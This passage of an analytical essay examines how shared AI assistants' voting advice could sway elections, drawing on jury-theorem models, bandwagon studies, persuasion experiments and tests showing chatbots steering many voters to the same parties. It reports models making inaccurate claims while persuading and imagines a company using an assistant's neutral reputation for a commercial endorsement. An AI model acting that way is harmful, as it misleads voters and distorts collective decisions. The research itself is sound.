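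In one variation, the shared hint was right only 60% of the time, which made it less accurate than a private hint. Members mostly ignored it, so they weren't following the shared hint just because it was there. Making the advice less prominent helped members use what they knew, but not enough to change most results. In a second variation, the researchers explained once at the start that the shared hint was right 70% of the time and left that figure off the voting screen. Members then stuck with their private hint 60% of the time, about twice as often as before, but the majority still chose the option the shared hint favored in 92% of decisions.

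This is the best direct evidence that a shared adviser can lower a group's accuracy, but the setting was chosen to make the damage large. The expert was barely better than a member, and the fifteen private hints were completely independent, which is never true of what fifteen neighbours know. Members also saw the advice only as a coloured box on a screen, with no reasons given. An assistant that explains why the $400 figure is wrong gives people something to check against what they know.

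The design also left the committee little to gain from using the adviser well. If it had counted the expert as one weighted voice, as in the five-member example, it would have been right about 89.7% of the time, one percentage point better than with no expert. The gain would be larger with a better adviser or a smaller committee.

### Voters who ask when their vote matters

Each person in the cascade model gains by being right individually, but in an election the whole town gets the same result. A strategic voter should therefore consider the only case in which a single vote changes that result, which is when the other votes are evenly split.

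Strategic voting can cancel the effect of voting order. If nine committee members vote aloud and the first three say Yes, a member who copies others will lean towards Yes. A strategic member reasons that their own vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, in which case later No votes will balance the early Yes votes. The member therefore learns nothing extra from the early votes and votes as they would in a secret ballot. Dekel and Piccione proved a general version of this in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*. They showed that any pattern of voting that is stable when everyone votes at once, treats all voters alike and uses their information is also stable in any voting order.

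The theorem describes what strategic voters can do but doesn't guarantee that they will do it. Angela Hung and Charles Plott (2001) ran laboratory votes in sequence under majority rule and still found some herding. Most voters in the Edinburgh experiment misjudged the simpler question about the computer, so there is little reason to expect such subtle reasoning from ordinary voters. The theorem also doesn't remove the problem of a shared adviser. If three of the nine members voted Yes on the same assistant's advice, an even split no longer means that the evidence on each side is equally strong.

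Economists have debated a similar question about public information. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) models people who want to choose correctly but also want to choose what others choose. They give a public announcement extra weight because it is the best guide to what everyone else will do. In their model, a more precise announcement can leave society worse off if people already have good private information.

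Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model, properly read, mostly favours openness. In the model, more precise public information does harm only if people care a great deal about matching each other and their private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. Precision here means the inverse of the variance. The pump operator may have that large an advantage over an assistant in judging one silting reservoir, but few voters have it on most of what is on a ballot.

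The argument applies only partly to voting. As Kawamura and Vlaseros point out, members of their committees got no reward for agreeing with one another, so the harm they found has a different cause. Tactical voting is closer to what Morris and Shin described. Voters who want to stop a candidate need to unite behind one rival, as Mia Taylor did with Claude's help in Los Angeles. Advice is useful to them partly because everyone else hears it too, even if the rival it names isn't the best one.

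### Votes about values

The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes. Whether the old reservoir will fail by 2040 is such a question, but whether a secure supply is worth $230 a year may not be. Some philosophers think that moral and political questions have correct answers. If they are right, the theorem could apply to those questions too. But a group that can't agree on what would count as a correct answer can't tell how accurate its adviser is.

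Part of the theorem still holds if each voter has their own correct answer, the option that serves that voter's interests or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes results in which people who each vote for what suits them tend to choose, by majority, the option that suits most of them. Suppose Yes would suit 60% of households in the reservoir town and No would suit 40%, and each household can tell which suits it 70% of the time. The Yes vote is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, so the option that suits most households wins.

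An assistant that recommended No to everyone would overturn that result once a little over 7% of voters followed it. Suppose it instead recommends the option that suits each household. If it is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes differ from one household to the next, the Yes vote rises to 56% when everyone follows the advice. So on questions of value, a shared assistant can strengthen the majority if it matches each household to an option rather than endorsing one option for everyone. But a factual mistake shared by all its recommendations would still push the whole town one way.

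Differences in values also weaken cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of diners who watch each other choose restaurants. A vegetarian learns little from a meat-eater's choice. If half the town wants growth and half wants to prevent it, a Yes sign on a stranger's lawn may reflect the stranger's view of growth more than anything the stranger knows about the reservoir. In some models where preferences vary widely enough, every choice still reveals a little of what the person knows, so cascades never form.

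Counting households also ignores how much each has at stake. If most of the town would gain a little from the reservoir but the farmer would lose a field to it, the option that suits most people may not do the most good overall. The theorem does not show how to compare the town's gains with the farmer's loss.

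## How far people follow early votes, endorsements and AI advice

Whether enough voters would copy an AI assistant to pass the 9.1% threshold depends on how readily people follow cues. We can't calculate this from a formula, but researchers have measured it for online ratings, exit polls, newspaper endorsements and conversations with AI. Most cues sway a few people in a hundred, but some have swayed many more, especially when nobody expected that cue from that source.

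### Early votes and known results

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether people copy earlier votes on a website where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Each comment randomly received a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or neither, so any later difference in ratings had to come from the fake vote and not from the quality of the comment.

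In an experiment on a site where users rate comments, a fake up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. If voters treat an assistant's advice the same way, undeserved praise for the reservoir bond would spread further than undeserved criticism. But rating a comment takes little effort and decides nothing, and even on this site the herding varied with the topic and with whether users saw the opinions of friends or enemies. The experiment strongly suggests that people copy each other, but it gives little indication of how many would do so when voting.

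French elections provide a test with real ballots. Until 2005, people in France's territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, voted partly or wholly after television had announced the mainland's result. These announcements were very accurate. In the 1981 run-off, the forecast gave the winner 51.7%, and the final count was 51.76%. A reform then moved voting in these territories to the Saturday before the mainland vote, when nobody yet knew the result.

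*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares the western territories with the eastern ones, which had always voted first. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. Most versions of the analysis estimate that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. The reform had no detectable effect in parliamentary elections, where mainland results did not decide the local seat. This makes it more likely that exit polls had lowered turnout in the presidential elections.

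The effect was smaller in the 2017 French presidential run-off, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while polling stations in France were still open. Turnout then fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, according to *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*.

Knowing the winner may also have changed whom people voted for. Before the reform, each extra point in a candidate's mainland lead went with about 1.2 extra points in the western territories, but afterwards the relationship turned negative. Morton and colleagues interpret this as a bandwagon effect, in which people join the winning side. The evidence isn't firm, because it rests on 60 local results, only 20 of them from after the reform, and politics in the territories may have drifted away from the mainland's. The data also can't show whether anyone switched sides or whether the winner's supporters were just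 keener to turn out.

An assistant that recommends nothing could still reduce turnout similarly. If a resident asks who is going to win, and the assistant reports that Yes is 20 points ahead, the resident may not bother to vote. The French voters were almost certain of the result, so an ordinary opinion poll would presumably discourage fewer people.

In American presidential primaries, people in late states can see how early states voted. *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries* (Knight and Schiff, 2010) used daily polls from the 2004 Democratic contest, in which John Kerry unexpectedly won early states and then took support from Howard Dean. It estimated that early voters had up to five times as much influence on the choice of candidate as late voters. This estimate depends heavily on the model, since Knight and Schiff's 2007 working paper put it at up to 20 times. The working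 paper's simulations also suggest that the race would have been closer if every state had voted on the same day.

Early wins don't always change the outcome. *The momentum myth* (Vanderbilt University, 2019) reports that Josh Clinton, a political scientist, looked for momentum in the 2016 primaries and concluded that holding them on different dates had not changed who won. This may be because Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were already famous, so voters learned little from an early win. If so, an assistant's advice would matter most in contests like the reservoir vote, where people start out knowing little.

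### When seeing other people's answers helps

The results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether copying makes a group less accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. The students answered each question five times, and some could see other people's estimates between rounds. The answers of those who could moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and these students grew more confident.

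*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 2017) reports a larger experiment, run online. In decentralised networks, each person saw the estimates of a few others, and everyone had the same number of contacts. These groups became more accurate as people revised their answers. In centralised networks, where one person's estimates reached everybody, the result depended on whether that person pulled the group towards the truth or away from it.

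Both results can be right. Suppose three residents guess what the bond would cost a typical home each year, and the true figure is about $230.

| | Ines | Dev | Joan | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First guesses | $220 | $300 | $410 | $310 |
| All move halfway to the average | $265 | $305 | $360 | $310 |
| Ines moves only a tenth of the way | $229 | $305 | $360 | $298 |
| All move halfway to an assistant's $400 | $310 | $350 | $405 | $355 |
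| All move halfway to an assistant's $230 | $225 | $265 | $320 | $270 |

When everyone moves towards the average at the same rate, the guesses bunch together and the average stays where it was. This is roughly what happened in Zurich. The average improves when people with good first guesses change them less than the others do. Becker and colleagues found this pattern, and Ines does the same in the third row after reading the repayment schedule. The Zurich groups had only twelve members each, so a modest improvement in the average could also have been hard to detect.

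An assistant that everyone consults is the centre of a centralised network. An estimate of $400 from the assistant increases the group's error, and an estimate of $230 greatly reduces it. So neither experiment shows that advice from a central source is bad in itself, but Becker's shows that the group loses its own way of correcting mistakes. Both experiments used numerical estimates, which advice can change more easily than votes. Moving Joan's guess from $410 to $360 doesn't change her vote if she would vote No at either price.

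### Endorsements that readers did not expect

A newspaper endorsement is the closest older equivalent of an AI assistant naming a candidate. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) used daily surveys of hundreds of people during the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. Because the data included which paper each person read, the study could compare a paper's readers before and after its endorsement. Readers became more likely to support the endorsed candidate, but mainly when the endorsement was credible, meaning it went against the paper's usual leaning.

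An earlier version, Knight and Chiang's *Media Bias and Influence* (2008), reports the size of the effects. When the New York Times endorsed Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News endorsed George W. Bush in 2000, each persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. Surprising endorsements that year by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times persuaded about 3%. The average effect across all papers, whether or not their endorsements were surprising, was too small to distinguish from zero. The link between an endorsement's credibility and its influence also weakened in some checks, such as one that allowed for a separate trend among each paper's readers.

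The explanation is that an endorsement shows only that the evidence for a candidate passed the paper's own bar, and a partisan paper sets a low bar for its own side. In the model, the credibility of an endorsement is

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{\varphi(t)}{1 - \Phi(t)}$$

Here $t$ is the bar, measured in standard deviations of the evidence, $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$, and $\Phi$ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of $t$. The result is the average strength of the evidence in the cases where the newspaper would endorse that candidate. The first three rows below use the study's estimates of how likely each newspaper was to make its endorsement, and the last row is for an invented assistant that endorses Yes only when the evidence is overwhelming.

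| Endorsement | Chance of making it | Credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times, for the Democrat | 90% | 0.2 |
| Dallas Morning News, for the Republican | 83% | 0.3 |
| Washington Post, for the Democrat | 54% | 0.7 |
| Assistant that rarely endorses, for Yes | 5% | 2.1 |

So a reputation for neutrality would make an assistant's rare endorsement more influential. On these figures, that endorsement would have about ten times the effect of the New York Times endorsing a Democrat. The model also predicts a larger effect when voters are unsure about the options, as many would be about a bond.

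The credibility an assistant gains by staying neutral is useful if it endorses options only for good reasons. Knight and Chiang found that readers discounted partisan newspapers so thoroughly that a known bias gave neither party a systematic advantage. But readers can only discount a bias they know about. If a company kept its assistant neutral for five years and then had it endorse Yes for commercial reasons, residents would trust the endorsement because of the assistant's past neutrality. A company could reduce this risk by publishing in advance the conditions under which its assistant will endorse an option.

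The Americans surveyed by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw nearly all AI models as leaning left. If people judge chatbot endorsements as they judge newspaper endorsements, these respondents would give little weight to a chatbot's endorsement of a Democrat and more to its endorsement of a Republican.

### British papers that changed sides

The largest effects come from Britain. During the 1997 election campaign, the Sun, which had strongly supported the Conservatives, endorsed Labour on its front page. The Daily Star, the Independent and the Financial Times, which had endorsed no party in 1992, also endorsed Labour. In *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift*, Ladd and Lenz (2009) followed these papers' readers through a survey that had interviewed the same people since 1992, so they knew which papers each person read before the switch.

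Among 211 readers of the switching papers, Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. Among 1,382 other voters, it rose from 32.2% to 43.0%. The rise was 8.6 percentage points larger among the readers. After adjusting in several ways for differences between the two groups, Ladd and Lenz conclude that the papers persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers. The higher figures come from only 102 habitual readers and are very imprecise.

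Even 10% is far more than the 3% for a surprising American endorsement. One reason may be that the British papers changed their news coverage as well as their editorials, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two. Readers of the Sun saw weeks of praise for Tony Blair, ending with his photograph on the front page on election day. An assistant whose everyday summaries leaned towards one side for a whole campaign would be more like that coverage than like a single editorial.

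The Sun's owner, Rupert Murdoch, reportedly ordered the switch, partly because Blair had made policy concessions to him. So readers who took the paper's advice were following a decision that may have had little to do with which party would govern better. An AI company's owners could make a similar bargain.

### AI that researchers told to persuade

Most experiments on AI and voting test a model instructed to persuade people. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that three rounds of messages moved people 2 to 3 points towards the model's candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

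Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where people who had opposed the model's candidate moved by about ten points. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of ten points or more. Voters probably had weaker opinions about that measure than about Trump, and the reservoir bond is more like the measure.

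These shifts do not necessarily change votes. Someone who moves from 30 to 33 on a scale of support for Harris will most likely still vote for Trump. Erikson notes that some Canadians and Americans did change how they planned to vote, but plans can change again before election day. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That may have made them warier than someone who asks an assistant for help and expects a fair answer.

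*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 British adults who each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and a model also told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month.

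Tailoring the argument to each person added less than half a point on average, so an assistant that gave everyone the same argument would be almost as persuasive as one that personalized it. A single 200-word message was about two-thirds as effective as a conversation, so an assistant could also sway the many people who read one answer and leave.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In Lin's experiments, models told to stick to facts still made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates. An assistant's persuasiveness is therefore a bad guide to whether its advice would improve a decision.

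Chatbots have quickly become more persuasive compared with human persuaders. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on the minimum wage and on college tuition for immigrants, and found them more persuasive than the advertisements.

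Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set AI against skilled persuaders who had cash incentives to succeed. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
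| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An assistant would thus have this advantage if it explained its recommendation at length, but not if it only answered "Vote Yes" in one line. This complicates the case for having assistants give reasons with their recommendations, because the reasons that let a resident check the advice also make it harder to resist.

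Persuading someone to act seems to work differently from changing their mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments, but the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Packing the conversation with information was effective at changing opinions but was the least effective way to get people to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the petition.

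If voting resembles signing, an assistant could affect a result by getting one side's supporters to the polls, without changing anyone's opinion. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that changes in opinion reliably predict votes. Voting may differ from signing, however, because signing a petition takes a minute and these participants were already being paid to take part in the conversation.

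### AI that only answers

When a resident asks ChatGPT about the bond, the model has no instructions to promote it. No published experiment seems to have let voters ask an ordinary assistant how to vote and then checked what they did. The closest studies each lack one part of that situation.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. With 572 participants in total, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

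The result contrasts sharply with another finding by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. Both experiments involved a chatbot, a charity and real money. The most obvious difference is that one model gave advice and the other was instructed to raise donations, but the participants and procedures also differed.

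A model can still sway people without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with three models that had no instructions to persuade. After five exchanges, the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The study again measured stated choices, minutes after the conversation. But the deliberately neutral chatbot that Sevi and colleagues tested barely affected how young people meant to vote, so careful instructions may remove much of the effect.

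A warning might also protect voters' judgement without the assistant refusing to give an opinion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a general warning helped participants resist a model that then tried to change their views. But a resident who has learned to distrust chatbots may also ignore one that correctly says the $400 figure is wrong.

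### From changed opinions to changed results

None of these AI experiments measured an effect on an election result. They recorded opinions, stated choices, signatures or donations, and involved too few people to change a result. The French study used official returns, but the western territories have only about 1.5% of France's voters, so they could almost never have changed who became president. In Britain, the Sun's switch may have brought Labour about half a million votes in 1997, but Labour would have won by a landslide without them. A similar number moved the other way when the paper returned to the Conservatives in 2010, and that election was close enough for them to matter.

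This rough calculation assumes that an assistant endorses Yes to everyone who asks, that those people would otherwise have split evenly, and that the endorsement persuades them as often as newspapers persuaded their readers. Each switch from No to Yes moves the margin by two votes. The middle column uses the 7% of Scottish voters who said they had used a chatbot to help them decide, and the last column uses a much higher, hypothetical share.

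| Share of askers who switch | Change in margin if 7% ask | Change in margin if 40% ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% (surprising American endorsement) | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% (low British estimate) | 1.4 points | 8 points |
| 25% (high British estimate) | 3.5 points | 20 points |

The askers would otherwise have split evenly, so each figure is also the share of the electorate that in effect copies the assistant. At 7% use, all three figures are well below the 9.1% threshold, although any of them could decide a close local vote. At 40% use, the low British estimate is close to the threshold and the high one is well above it. The real effect would be smaller if the assistant gave different users different answers.

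Researchers could test such estimates as Morton and colleagues did. If a company started or stopped giving recommendations in some places before others, researchers could compare the official results in places with and without them.

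## Whether assistants give the same mistaken advice

The estimates above assume that everyone who asks gets the same answer. In practice, assistants mostly try to match each voter to a party, and matching errors do little harm if they send some voters too far left and others too far right. Researchers in Japan, the Netherlands and Denmark have tested this matching by describing large numbers of invented voters to chatbots. In all three countries, the recommendations clustered on a few parties, and models from different companies often favoured the same ones.

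### What the models told left-leaning voters in Japan

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models (two from OpenAI, one from Google and two from xAI) in the week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. They sent 36,300 requests in Japanese, using the same 1,100 profiles each day. Each profile described a man or woman from an urban or rural part of one of 11 regions, and nearly all added one political opinion, such as that Japan should keep its pacifist constitution. The model had to search the web and name one of 11 parties on the first line of its answer.

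Miyazaki and Hall put the effect of a stated opinion at 50 to 98 percentage points, against 0.5 to 7 points for gender or region. A matching tool should respond to opinions in this way, although the large figures apply only to the issues with the strongest effects. The trouble is where left-leaning voters ended up. This table shows how much an opinion raised or lowered the Communist Party's share of recommendations, in percentage points, compared with profiles that stated no opinion:

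| Opinion | GPT-4o Mini (OpenAI) | GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI, web search only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the constitution as it is | +54.4 | +65.8 | +37.3 | +97.4 |
| Ban corporate donations | +33.8 | +84.7 | +88.3 | +97.7 |
| Move away from nuclear power | +74.6 | +27.5 | +32.1 | +90.5 |
| Build friendlier relations with China | +0.5 | +60.4 | +41.7 | −0.3 |
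| Cut the consumption tax | +5.1 | −7.3 | +5.8 | −1.6 |

The Communists hold about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. Whenever they took a left-leaning position on an issue, at least one other party shared it, usually the Social Democrats and often Reiwa, another small left-wing party. A tool that broke ties at random would have spread these voters among the three parties.

Each profile gave at most one opinion, so several parties often fitted it equally well, and most of the individual answers were defensible. The error appears only when the answers are counted together. The experiment probably overstates the problem for someone who describes their politics at length, because a second or third opinion helps the model distinguish between the parties.

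The answers about China are harder to defend. In a newspaper questionnaire before the election, the Communists were neutral on whether Japan should strengthen relations with China, while the Social Democrats and the right-leaning Innovation party favoured it. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini still recommended the Communists to many voters who wanted friendlier relations, perhaps because of the party's name.

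These results do not amount to a general left-wing bias. When profiles stated no opinion, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the governing Liberal Democrats 41% to 50% of the time and the Communists less than 2% of the time. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to name a party for more than half of these profiles. Testing only the models' default preferences would have missed the skew.

### Open party sites and blocked newspapers

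Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models can access. The Communist Party's free online newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, is open to the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, while major Japanese newspapers try to block them. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When asked to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models almost always classified newspapers and broadcasters correctly but sometimes labelled party pages as news. That label may be correct for *Akahata*, which has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news reports.

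This explanation is plausible, but the study's data fit it only partly. The web-only version of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, so the blocks were evidently incomplete. Yet it favoured the Communists more strongly than most of the other models did. In March the researchers repeated the test with web search switched off. The pattern weakened a lot in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini but hardly at all in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, so live search can't be the whole cause. The training data may have the same imbalance, because free articles are also easier to collect for training.

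Even a partial effect would be easy to exploit. Hall expects parties to flood the web with pages written for models, and predicts on Free Systems that they will also lobby AI companies over how models describe them. In the reservoir town, the No campaign could start a "Reservoir News" site with bylines and daily articles, keep it open to every crawler, and include a separate page for each question a resident might type. If the local newspaper blocks crawlers, the false figure of $400 a year may be the only one that any assistant finds. A single web page could reach the users of every assistant that searches the web, without the campaign having to deliver a leaflet to each household.

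Hall suggests that election commissions or non-partisan groups publish all parties' positions in one machine-readable format, and that news publishers license their articles to AI companies. Two of Japan's largest newspapers, the Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei, have instead sued the AI search company Perplexity for $14.9 million each. They have good commercial reasons, but if publishers keep their reporting out of assistants, party material will make up a larger share of the remaining sources.

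### The Dutch and Danish tests

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), ran a similar test before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). In 56% of cases the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. They recommended the PVV in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25% (DutchNews.nl, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). The AP found that one of the four chatbots recommended one of these two parties in more than 80% of cases.

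Parliament had 15 parties, and each contributed the same number of profiles, so a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would have named those two parties about 13% of the time. Security Management reports that the chatbots almost never put the BBB, the CDA, the SGP or DENK first, even for profiles that matched those parties' views. In the election that followed, the CDA won 18 of the 150 seats, and D66, which the chatbots also seldom chose, narrowly came first.

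Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that "one party on the left kind of sucked up all the votes" on that side, and one party did the same on the right. He thinks that once a model has placed a voter on the left or right, it picks whichever party there looks like a safe choice, and that it has trouble distinguishing parties with similar programmes. But party size alone doesn't explain the choices, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with little press coverage, surprisingly often, and in Japan they settled on a very small party.

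For the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Less than 1% of their recommendations mentioned a local party, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on Beeble's company blog, which is a weaker source than the authority itself. Local parties had won about a third of the vote at the previous municipal elections. If the figure is right, this is the clearest case of a shared error in any of these tests, since all five assistants left out the same parties. It is also the case most like the reservoir vote, about which there is little reliable information online.

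In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen team tested models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in February and March 2026. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper-style policy quiz. The models had to rely on what they learned in training. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never ranked the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, one of the country's traditional governing parties, first for any voter.

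The models weren't simply steering voters towards their own positions. When they answered such quizzes themselves, they all came out in the centre or on the left, but Liberal Alliance is a right-wing, free-market party. The German study found something similar, since Gemini's mistakes mostly put voters in the correct bloc but the wrong party.

Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse voting advice, as they refuse help with improvised weapons. A rule that models follow only some of the time would create its own bias. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused to name a party for 21% of profiles with a right-leaning opinion and 16% of those with a left-leaning one. It refused for 38% of profiles that wanted to keep out more foreign workers, so that side of the immigration debate got less help than the other.

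### How a matching error differs from an endorsement

An assistant that sends every left-leaning voter to the Communists hasn't endorsed the Communists, because a conservative who asks gets a different answer. The shared error lies in the step from a voter's views to a party. Suppose half of a country's voters are on the left, split evenly among four parties with 12.5% of the vote each, and 7% of all voters follow an assistant:

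| What the assistant does | Party A | Each other left-wing party | The left in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Sends left-leaning followers to A and the rest to parties on the right | 15.1% | 11.6% | 50% |
| Endorses A to everyone | 18.6% | 11.6% | 53.5% |

The matching error doesn't change the balance between left and right, but it puts A 3.5 points ahead of its allies. Under proportional representation, that could decide who leads a coalition or whether a small party wins any seats. Where only the leading candidate wins, the error might even help the left by uniting its voters behind one candidate.

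Mistaken advice is also harder to notice when it fits the voter's politics. If an assistant told a conservative to vote Communist, the conservative would probably object and might tell a reporter. If it names a left-leaning party to a left-leaning voter, the voter has no reason to suspect that it named the same party to everyone like them.

With only two options, the error is in the facts that connect a voter's values to Yes or No. Suppose the assistant relies on the No leaflet's figure of $400 a year when the bond's true cost is about $230. A resident who would pay up to $500 for a secure supply still gets the right recommendation, and so does one who would pay only $100. The assistant misleads only residents whose limit is between $230 and $400, but it pushes all of them towards No.

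### Whether asking several assistants helps

A careful voter might ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and go with the majority. How much this helps depends on how often they are wrong about the same things. If each pair of advisers has errors with correlation r, then n advisers are worth roughly this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. If the errors have correlation r, averaging divides the variance by only n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the effective number of independent advisers. With r = 0.5, nine models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent advisers. Adding more models never raises this number above 1/r, which here is 2.

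Measurements suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options and models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

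Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions were correct. Among freely downloadable models from different families, the average correlation was close to 0.6. This is a latent correlation, meaning that it describes the underlying tendency to get an item wrong and not the yes-or-no errors themselves. For models that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37, so nine of them are worth about 2.3 independent advisers. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the majority would then be wrong this often:

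| Models consulted | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if latent correlation is 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13.9% |

Consulting a second and third assistant therefore helps a little, and consulting more adds hardly anything. Asking the same assistant three times is almost useless, because repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00. None of these tests involved parties or ballot measures, so the correlation for voting advice could be higher or lower.

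Sasahara and colleagues warn about the reassurance people take from agreement among assistants, and that agreement is weaker evidence when the assistants' errors are correlated. With the same numbers, three independent assistants would all be wrong 0.8% of the time, compared with 6.4% for three correlated ones. A left-leaning Japanese voter who opposed changing the constitution and asked all five models would probably have heard "Communist Party" from most of them, which would have looked like confirmation.

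On China, by contrast, a second opinion would have been useful. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini often named the Communists and the other three models hardly ever did, so someone who asked two of them might have noticed the conflict and looked up the parties' positions. Judging by the formula, though, a different kind of source is probably more useful than another chatbot. For a party vote that could be StemWijzer, which uses the parties' own positions. In the reservoir town it could be the retired pump operator, whose mistakes have little to do with what is on the web.

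### Newer models, better sources and voting facts

The Japanese skew persisted in newer models. In mid-March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated a smaller version of the test on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, their companies' most capable models at the time. Left-leaning opinions raised the Communist share of recommendations by 39 to 60 percentage points, compared with 29 to 60 for the older models. Each new model answered only 100 profiles per condition, and the election was already over, so small differences mean little. Still, the figures don't suggest that the skew was fading. The models of late 2026 would need a new test.

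The case for better sources is somewhat stronger. Before Germany's 2025 election, Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched Wahl.Chat, which answers questions from party manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto doesn't address the point. A party therefore no longer benefits from having a busier website, though it can still benefit from a vaguer manifesto. Schimpf believes Wahl.Chat was less biased than ordinary chatbots but concedes that a determined user can still push it towards one side. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a stricter Dutch version, which explains terms and statements using text researchers wrote in advance and doesn't choose a party.

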